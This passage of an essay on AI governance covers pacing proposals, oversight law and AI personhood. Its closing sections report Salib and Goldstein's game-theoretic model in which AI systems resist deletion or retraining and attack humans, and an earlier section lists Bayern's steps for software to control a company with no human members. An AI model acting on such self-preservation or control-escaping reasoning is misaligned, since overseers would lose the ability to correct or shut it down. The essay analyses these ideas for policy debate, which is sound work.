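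Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. If an AI that nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

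Even these figures probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Suppose a new model makes research 25 per cent faster. Work that takes 90 days with the old model would take 72 with the new one, so a 90-day wait would delay research by 18 days, and six such waits would delay it by about three and a half months. If the new model made research three times as fast, each wait would delay it by 60 days. The rule would therefore slow progress most when self-improvement was fastest, which is a point in its favour.

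OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes a different kind of limit, on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This is close to what Anna needs, since she is threatened by the gap in ability rather than by any absolute level. But the limit would depend on which people AI is compared with. If enhanced humans set the standard, the limit on AI would rise as their abilities did, and Anna would fall behind both.

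### Who gains from the rules, and what legislatures have done

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as objecting that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while firms with many small custom models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory audits and resident evaluators, because an evaluation team that costs $10 million a year is a minor expense for a large developer but would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by exempting less capable models, although safety advocates warn that small models which anyone can download and alter carry their own risks.

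The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which applies only to unusually capable new models. That rule also does not obviously help Anthropic against its main rivals. If a competitor finishes its model 60 days after Anthropic and both must wait 90 days, the competitor is still 60 days behind.

Critics who favour regulation also distrust the plan's source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was leading that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. A self-interested proposal can still be sound. The gene therapy companies that asked for a moratorium on edited babies in 2025 were also protecting their business. But their moratorium did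 not cover anything they sold, whereas Anthropic would help write the rules for its main product.

No legislature appears to have prohibited superintelligence. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most capable models to take steps such as assessing risks or publishing safety plans, but both let them keep making models more capable. VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws" in Washington on 2 December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In September, six companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

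Officials have used older powers to restrict access to finished models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These measures did not restrict the creation of models.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill as reported sets no conditions for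 lifting the ban on superintelligence.

### How far the analogy with embryo editing holds

A ban on superintelligence would be harder to apply than the embryo statutes. Those statutes forbid putting an edited embryo into a body, and a clinician knows beforehand whether the act is lawful. Developers learn a model's abilities largely by training and testing it, so they may not know beforehand whether it will count as superintelligent. The Sanders bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. AI already exceeds human experts at many tasks and falls short at others, so a court would have to decide how many tasks were enough to meet the first test. Amodei's waiting period is easier to apply because it forbids a particular use of a model for a fixed time.

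A breach of that rule would still be hard to detect. Large training runs need data centres that are difficult to hide, but an inspector outside cannot tell what the chips are computing. Amodei notes that companies have long used AI for dull tasks such as writing code to filter data, and the same model could also redesign the training method. Regulators of embryo transfers have a similar problem and rely on clinics' records. AI regulators would have to rely on evaluators inside each company.

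Regulators would have far fewer actors to watch in AI than in embryo editing, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while thousands of fertility clinics could in principle transfer an edited embryo. But the AI companies compete directly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory thinks it can risk slowing down alone. Suppose two companies would each gain 10 if both waited and 6 if both raced, while a company that raced alone would gain 12 and leave its rival with 1. Each gains more by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a law that made them both wait. By contrast, a fertility clinic that refuses to edit embryos loses few patients to a rival that offers editing.

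A ban on embryo editing can also survive a few violations. Three edited children have been born without changing Anna's position. But a single superintelligence outside anyone's control could defeat a ban on AI. An AI ban would have to bind at least the United States and China, and governments can fail to conclude a treaty even when they agree on what to prohibit, as happened with the proposed cloning treaty.

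Forgoing superhuman AI would mean giving up much more than forgoing embryo editing, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use embryo selection instead. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute answers that AI tools could deliver many such benefits without superintelligence. If so, a ban would sacrifice less than Amodei's forecast implies, but nobody yet knows how much of the benefit depends on the most capable systems.

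The potential profits from embryo editing and AI differ just as widely. Only a few start-ups hope to sell embryo editing, while Anthropic, according to Karpf, has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 it recommends partly to pressure from investors. Companies with so much to gain are still asking for limits, which is some evidence that their fear is real.

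Harm from AI would also appear faster than harm from human enhancement. Governments would have decades to respond to an enhanced class, because edited children must first grow up. Companies release new AI models within months of one another, and a dangerous one could do damage before a legislature could act. China passed its criminal ban more than two years after the first edited births. A similar delay after the first serious loss of control over an AI system might be too long.

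Heritable gene edits and superhuman AI are both hard to undo. Nobody can remove an edit from every cell of a living person, and the law must protect that person's life and right to have children. But the edit spreads slowly, since a carrier with one edited copy of a gene who has two children passes it on to one of them on average. A company that holds every copy of an AI model can delete it without harming any human being. Once someone steals or publishes the model, though, others can make thousands of copies in a day, and recall becomes practically impossible.

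### Whether the embryo bans are evidence that restraint works

Restraint over embryo editing is encouraging for supporters of a ban on superintelligence. The tools are cheap and clinics are widespread, yet no edited births have become known since 2019. China imprisoned the scientist responsible for the known births instead of exploiting a national lead. The American budget provision has survived under three presidents, and Japan replaced weak guidelines with a criminal law before any edited birth was reported there. Gregory Stock expected economic incentives to defeat any treaty on heritable modification. There is no worldwide treaty, and rival states are restrained by little more than national law and professional disapproval, yet no government is known to have started a programme to breed abler citizens.

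A sceptic can reply that those who observed the ban on heritable editing gave up almost nothing. Editing was unsafe, and parents who wanted a more intelligent child could get more from embryo selection. Restraint was weaker where a technique offered people something they wanted. Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement when it offered some women a chance of healthy children, American companies sell embryo rankings by predicted intelligence, and investors moved into heritable editing as the tools improved. This suggests that the ban held mainly because people lost little by waiting.

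The sceptic's explanation seems better, though incomplete. Waiting required little sacrifice partly because the bans and the scandal kept investors and able scientists away, so early restraint made later restraint easier. AI no longer has that advantage, since its leading companies are already large and publicly committed to building more capable systems. Anthropic's conduct gives a rough measure of how difficult restraint now is. It accepts 14 days alone, and wants 60 to 90 under a law that would bind its competitors. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. That is hard to fault as a moral principle, but each company would sacrifice much less under a law that bound them all.

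### Resilience as an alternative

A different response is to prepare society for capable AI rather than rely on keeping it away. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative but expect its effects to unfold at the pace of human and organisational change. They argue that many AI executives and their fiercest critics make the same mistake of treating the technology's capability as nearly the only thing that matters. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They think slowing down can provide valuable time but should not become a goal in itself.

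They also have reason to think the most feared kind of self-improvement is not imminent. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between AI performance on such work and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. That gap could close, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

For Anna, resilience might mean a bank that can restore her account after an AI-assisted theft, or a school that can keep teaching when its software fails. Such measures help even if a ban fails or superintelligence never arrives. They also make a delay worthwhile, since people can use the time to put them in place. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says that postponing training freed Anthropic's staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems.

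Resilience is also limited, because it depends on institutions that can recognise and correct problems. If Anna's bank could detect AI fraud only by trusting another AI that none of its staff understood, its defences would be only as reliable as that AI.

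## Rights to a human decision and roles reserved for humans

Many banks already let software decide who may borrow. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives unenhanced applicants some protection from this. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 therefore reserves some decisions for humans, but its exceptions allow much of the automation it would otherwise restrict.

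### Automated decisions under Article 22

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea of a right to a human decision to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

A decision is not "solely" automated if a human takes a meaningful part in it. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that a token review does not count, so a bank can't avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve every score. They also read the article as a prohibition, which means a bank can break it even if no customer complains.

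Article 22 has three exceptions. A bank may automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, the customer can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. For many loans, then, Article 22 amounts to a right to appeal to a human after a machine has refused. A customer who needs money will probably consent. The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, points out that human rights treaties don't usually mention waiver in this way, and that consent online is often a formality.

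Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. In a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said it had refused nobody, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. In February 2025 the court added that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or a court.

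Penalties for unlawful automated decisions can be heavy. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers had complained and that the authority examined the years 2018 to 2022. A driver who lost an account in 2018 therefore waited eight years for a decision. Uber has appealed, as Rijo reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority found that no human had reviewed the deactivations, which made the breach fairly clear, but cases are harder to judge when a human review took place and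 may have changed nothing.

### A refused loan

Suppose Anna lives in Berlin and applies online for a €20,000 loan. A credit agency's model uses her payment record and other data to estimate a 6 per cent chance that she will default. The bank's limit is 5 per cent, so its website refuses her within seconds. Because the bank relies almost entirely on the agency's figure, Article 22 also applies to the agency under the SCHUFA ruling. Anna asks for an explanation and learns that an unpaid phone bill counted heavily against her. A court cancelled that bill two years ago. She asks for a human review and sends the court's judgment, and a loan officer has the record corrected. The new estimate is 4 per cent, so she gets the loan.

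This review works because Anna knows a fact missing from the model's data and the officer can check it. Now suppose her record is accurate, but she thinks the score is unfair to her. The officer handles 40 appeals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 minutes for each, and the screen shows her score without the reasons for it. If the officer approves the loan and Anna defaults, a manager will want to know why the officer ignored the warning, but nobody will ask about a refusal. The officer agrees with the model in 98 per cent of appeals. The bank can prove that a human considered Anna's case, but the review hardly improved her chances.

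The model could be right 98 per cent of the time, so that figure does not prove that the review is a sham. A regulator could check by planting errors in some files and counting how many the officers catch, though Article 22 does not expressly require this. European data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment as their joint enforcement topic for 2027, and Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that they will look at whether human review is real.

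### The AI Act and the amending package

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Another article requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules will cover systems that assess creditworthiness, which count as high-risk.

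The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it postponed the rules for credit, employment and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a welfare office may have longer to comply than a bank. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. That right depends on the same classification, so Anna probably can't use it before December 2027 either, though the GDPR already gives her something similar.

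A separate part of the package would rewrite Article 22 itself. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposal turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also make a large concession by letting a bank call automation necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision, as loan officers did for generations.

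The member states have resisted some of it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, again includes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble still appears to let companies automate decisions that humans could take. The governments settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They can negotiate with the European Parliament only once it has a position too, which should happen in February, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the two agree.

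Rijo explains that British law reversed its default on 5 February 2026 and now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve especially sensitive data such as health records.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and it has articles on dignity, autonomy and oversight. It also requires that people be able to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed, but no article expressly gives them a right to a human decision.

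The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from Council members. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

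Even then, the treaty might not help Anna much, because each state may decide whether to apply its principles directly to companies or to deal with them by other means. The EU has declared that it will rely on the AI Act, so her bank's main duties would still be the ones that start in December 2027.

### Roles reserved outright

Article 22 lets a machine decide under certain conditions. Other laws keep the machine out of a role whatever the client wants.

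In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it conduct therapy with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material. It is less clear about general-purpose chatbots that nobody advertises as therapists, which many lonely people are likely to use.

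The reservation with the highest stakes concerns nuclear weapons. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing such a decision. A court would be unlikely to enforce these statements of policy. They also do not prevent AI from sorting the warnings that reach the president. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Petrov could assess this reason for doubt himself, but a president with ten minutes and an AI summary might have no such reason.

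Laws on who may be a judge seldom mention humans, because their drafters assumed judges would be human. They require a law degree, a licence or citizenship, which an AI system cannot have while it lacks legal personhood. Italy's 2025 AI law is more explicit. According to Shany, it lets AI support the courts provided that the judge always remains responsible for the decision. But Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models already act like judges when they interpret language and choose between courses of action. If Anna's loan contract sends complaints to an AI system first, most customers may never reach a court, and a rule about who may be a judge will not help them.

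The legal profession is reserved for humans more loosely. American states generally let only licensed lawyers practise law. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. The AI does much of the work, but regulated solicitors remain answerable for what it produces.

### Whether overseers catch the machine's mistakes

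All these rules assume that a human who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Ben Green tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which compared 41 oversight policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies required, and that the policies made it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems because a human seemed to be in charge. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

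More recent experiments support Green. In the one closest to Anna's case, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some were advised by a system designed to be fair and others by one that discriminated, and the two groups were about equally likely to follow the advice.

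In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among job applicants. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were ordinary people recruited online. Experienced recruiters might resist more, but the European study gives little reason to expect it.

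Training is the usual remedy, and the AI Act relies on it. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower on average. The trial was small, but the bad advice lowered the scores of professionals who were trained to use AI and working in their own field.

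Overseers can also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed. If the effect is real, though, a law that requires a human to be ready to take over when the machine fails must also ensure that the human keeps practising.

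Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 paper and found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the humans were the better judges and to hurt when the AI was. As AI improves, there will be more decisions that adding a human tends to make worse.

### When the machine is more accurate

The central difficulty for any right to a human decision is that the human may make more mistakes than the machine. Suppose a bank's model misjudges 50 of every 1,000 loan applicants, while its loan officers would misjudge 100. An applicant who insists on a human from the start doubles her risk of a wrong decision. Letting officers correct the model might not help either. If they catch 20 of its 50 mistakes but overturn 60 of its 950 correct decisions, the bank ends up with 90 errors. When all errors matter equally,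 review helps only if officers are right more than half the time when they overrule the model, and in this example they are right in 20 of 80 cases.

A right of appeal is less risky for Anna than a right to have a human make the initial decision. Only refused applicants appeal, so the officer can turn a refusal into an approval but can't take a loan away from her. The appeal can leave her worse off only if the officer approves a loan that she can't repay.

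When a role is reserved for humans, people can't choose a machine instead. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults, and users with depression reported an average fall of 51 per cent in their symptoms. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. But a waiting list is also the alternative for many people, and Shany expects some of them to claim better-than-human services as a right, for instance under the right to the highest attainable standard of health.

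The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that a right to a human decision has any general justification. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Anna could then challenge the bank's model for inaccuracy or discrimination, but not merely because it is a model.

Defenders of a right to a human decision often appeal to dignity. Shany argues that AI systems treat people according to the groups they resemble, and that they cannot feel empathy or regard anyone as a full human being. Yet human officials also sort people into types, and an officer with 12 minutes per file has little time for empathy. The argument seems strongest where a decision judges the person, as a prison sentence does, and weaker for decisions like Anna's overdraft limit, which seems to have little bearing on her dignity.

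Accountability is another reason to require a human decision. Shany warns that when a system has passed through many companies and behaves unpredictably, victims may find no particular human to hold responsible. Naming an officer formally solves that problem, but an officer who had no real chance to spot the error would only be taking the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Making the bank liable for its model's mistakes would help Anna more than naming an officer, and it would not require a human to take part in the decision.

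Contestability is probably the best of the three, because it doesn't require humans to be more accurate on average. Anna knew about the cancelled phone bill, information the model lacked. Huq's supporters could answer that she might as well send the court's judgment to a second machine, and for plain facts they may be right. But Anna might accept the facts and dispute the standard, for example because she thinks a bank should not penalize people for moving house often. A more accurate forecast does not answer that complaint, so somebody with the authority to change the bank's policy has to hear it.

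Even this argument weakens as the gap in ability widens. If no ordinary officer could understand the model's reasons, an officer could listen to Anna but could not tell whether her objections had merit. The bank might then hire enhanced officers who could, and Article 22 would allow this because it requires a human but not an unenhanced one. Anna would get a human decision, but she could follow the officer's reasoning no better than the model's.

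### Drafting wider rights

Shany thinks the existing rules on AI fall short of human rights law and proposes an international AI bill of human rights. The GDPR protects people only where there is some connection with the EU, and both it and the AI Act have broad exceptions for national security. General human rights treaties cover everyone, but their drafters did not have opaque software in mind. Shany's white paper sets out seven principles for the bill, covering access to AI, data protection, bias, explanation, manipulation, human decisions and accountability. Shany would begin with a nonbinding text, as UNESCO did for the human genome. Shany knows that many human rights lawyers fear "rights inflation", the worry Hopkins raised about enhancement.

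Shany also goes beyond decisions, suggesting that providers of medicine, education, child-rearing and care for old or disabled people should perhaps not offer AI alone when the person affected objects. This avoids much of the objection that AI may be more accurate than people. If Anna wants another person's company in old age, a machine that makes fewer mistakes with her medication is no substitute, though she may want the machine as well. The obstacle would be the cost of human carers.

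The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, set up a working group in 2026 to ask what new or updated rights people need. Its members include academics from Oxford and Toronto. The center's *Announcing the “Preserving What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI”* lists five areas: relationships, cognitive capacities, inner life, identity and work. The group planned to publish a report in the summer of 2026.

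It aims to protect what is "deeply, uniquely human" in each area, but the word "uniquely" could cause trouble, because rights that cover only what machines cannot do would shrink every time machines improve. Anna's friendships and her teaching would deserve protection even if an AI system could imitate both, because she has reasons to want human friends and her pupils have reasons to want a human teacher.

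## Denying legal rights to AI systems, or granting some

Laws that reserve certain jobs for humans do not determine who may own the firms that offer those jobs. AI systems cannot own firms in their own name today because the law treats them as property. Several American states have enacted part of this position. Some legal scholars instead propose giving capable AI systems a few rights, because they think humans will be safer if those systems have something to gain from peace.

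### State laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's House Bill 720 of 2022 denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, in a list that also includes plants, land and bodies of water. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as about personhood for AI.

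Companies in Idaho are still legal persons, although Fox News describes the state's law as reserving legal rights and personhood for human beings. The laws mainly stop judges and city councils from recognising an AI system as a person, which no judge or council had tried to do. A later legislature could repeal them by an ordinary majority, so they give Anna, the unenhanced schoolteacher, no lasting guarantee.

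Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further. Its main prohibitions would prevent an AI system from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business, marrying, or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill would also declare all AI systems nonsentient. Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, has said he wants the marriage clause to stop AI from acquiring a spouse's powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone. Missouri legislators have introduced a similar bill.

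The liability clause would probably help ordinary people most. If AI systems cannot bear liability, a company that harms Anna cannot escape it by blaming its software. But the bill also makes users liable, so Anna might have to pay if her AI assistant damages somebody's business in a way she could not have foreseen. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any program or device that can imitate human thinking, for example by learning or solving problems. Such a broad definition does no harm in a rule about owning property, since nobody wants ordinary software to own any, but it could extend the liability rule to a great deal of that software.

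Ohio's House Bill 469 has had at least two committee hearings. It was still in committee in April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*), and it will lapse at the end of December unless both chambers pass it.

### Minnesota's amendment on speech

In March 2026 a bipartisan group of Minnesota legislators proposed amending the state constitution to say that the right to speak, write and publish freely "does not apply to artificial intelligence" (Minnesota Legislature, *SF 4114*, 2026). Voters would have decided on the amendment in November. But LegiPlex's *Minnesota Senate Bill SF4114* (2026) records no step after the bill's introduction, and the legislature adjourned in May, so the proposal seems to have failed before reaching the ballot.

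One sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, argued that AI programs "aren't people, they are platforms built by people". *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that she cited the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. When the family sued, the company claimed that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output. A federal court rejected that argument, and the case later settled.

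The amendment would have done little about such a claim, because a state constitution cannot reduce federal constitutional protection. But it might have affected people who use AI. A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that AI is a tool and that the people who use it keep their right to speak. Suppose Anna uses an AI system to draft a leaflet against the school chain that rejected her. The amendment does not say whether the leaflet would still count as her speech under Minnesota law. A better text would have denied the right to AI systems and expressly preserved it for people who use them.

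Even that text would not cover companies, which have their own free speech rights under federal law. A company could have its AI system write a million political messages, then claim them as corporate speech.

### Companies without human members

Company law may contain a larger gap. Since 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing statutes let software control a company that has no humans in it. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of firm whose owners are called members.

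1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the firm, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers money and other assets to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company is still a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The program has no rights but controls how the company uses its own. Under many state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that some of these laws let the operating agreement override that rule. If it can't, the founder could set up two companies that own each other, so that each has a member without needing a human one. No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement.

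If such a company cheats Anna out of $40,000 and has only $5,000 in its account, she can recover no more than $5,000. Victims of ordinary companies are often in the same position, because limited liability protects the owners. But a prosecutor can charge an ordinary company's managers, and a court can sometimes make its owners pay. In Bayern's company, the only person left to pursue is the founder, who may have resigned years ago.

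The personhood laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would not clearly prevent this, because the legal person is the company, not the program. Ohio's ban on AI leadership comes closer to preventing it, but American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a founder could form the company elsewhere. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human. Delaware has no such rule for managers of an LLC. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that members govern through computer code.

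States could close much of the gap by requiring every company to have an identifiable human at the end of its chain of owners, and by dissolving any company that loses its last human owner. They would find it harder to deal with a human owner who approves whatever the software proposes, because the software may still make the decisions even if the law bars AI systems from owning property.

### Why both sides attack when AI has no rights

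Salib and Goldstein (2026) worry instead, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that an AI system without rights has nothing to lose. They consider systems of roughly human ability that plan ahead and have somewhat different goals from humans. An owner may legally delete or retrain such a system, and usually will, because a system that shares, say, 80 per cent of the owner's goals is worth much more to the owner than one that shares 40 per cent. The system cannot achieve its own goals once it is deleted or retrained, so it has reason to resist. Because police and soldiers would side with the owner, it also has reason to disable humans in general.

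In the model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. The table shows what each side gets, and higher numbers are better.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
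| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have received 3,000 if they had ignored each other. Competing AI companies face similar incentives when they decide whether to slow down.

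The order of the numbers matters more than their size. That order rests on four assumptions about fighting: the winner takes resources the loser would have used, war destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than defending, and two attacks destroy more than one attack does. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

A right not to be deleted can solve the problem only if there is enough for humans and the AI to share. Salib and Goldstein model the right by letting humans make the AI work for them within legal limits, so that an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Since the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, the total must be more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack yielded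 3,999 instead of 5,000, both sides would still want to attack in the original game, but no division could satisfy them both. Humans also give something up every day to honor the right, so the AI has reason to expect that they will eventually withdraw it.

### How contracts change the payoffs

Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But they could make smaller deals. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked.

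Suppose each side gains 3 from such a deal when both perform and 1 when neither does. Without courts, a party that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so nobody trades. If courts award damages, each side gets 2 when one of them breaks the contract, so both do best by performing.

A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends the game and a deal can be followed by another. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001. If both expect to trade for longer than that, the choice becomes:

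| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | Each side more than 5,000 |

Besides the right to make contracts, the AI needs two other rights for those contracts to be worth anything. It must be able to own property, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It must also be able to sue people who harm it, or they could dictate terms by threatening to damage it. The law already gives companies all three rights.

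Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights. An AI system with a right to privacy could secretly develop dangerous abilities, and one with a right to reproduce could copy itself until AI systems far outnumbered humans. They also oppose a right to self-improvement, because humans who expected an AI to become far stronger would have a reason to attack it early. They make no firm prediction about voting rights, but point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts without a vote.

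The contract model does not guarantee peace. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. The more future trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, the AI should trade only if it is almost certain that humans will too. At 6,000, it should trade if it thinks the chance of that is above 50 per cent, and at 14,000, above 10 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because giving up something valuable without being forced to is good evidence that humans intend to trade.

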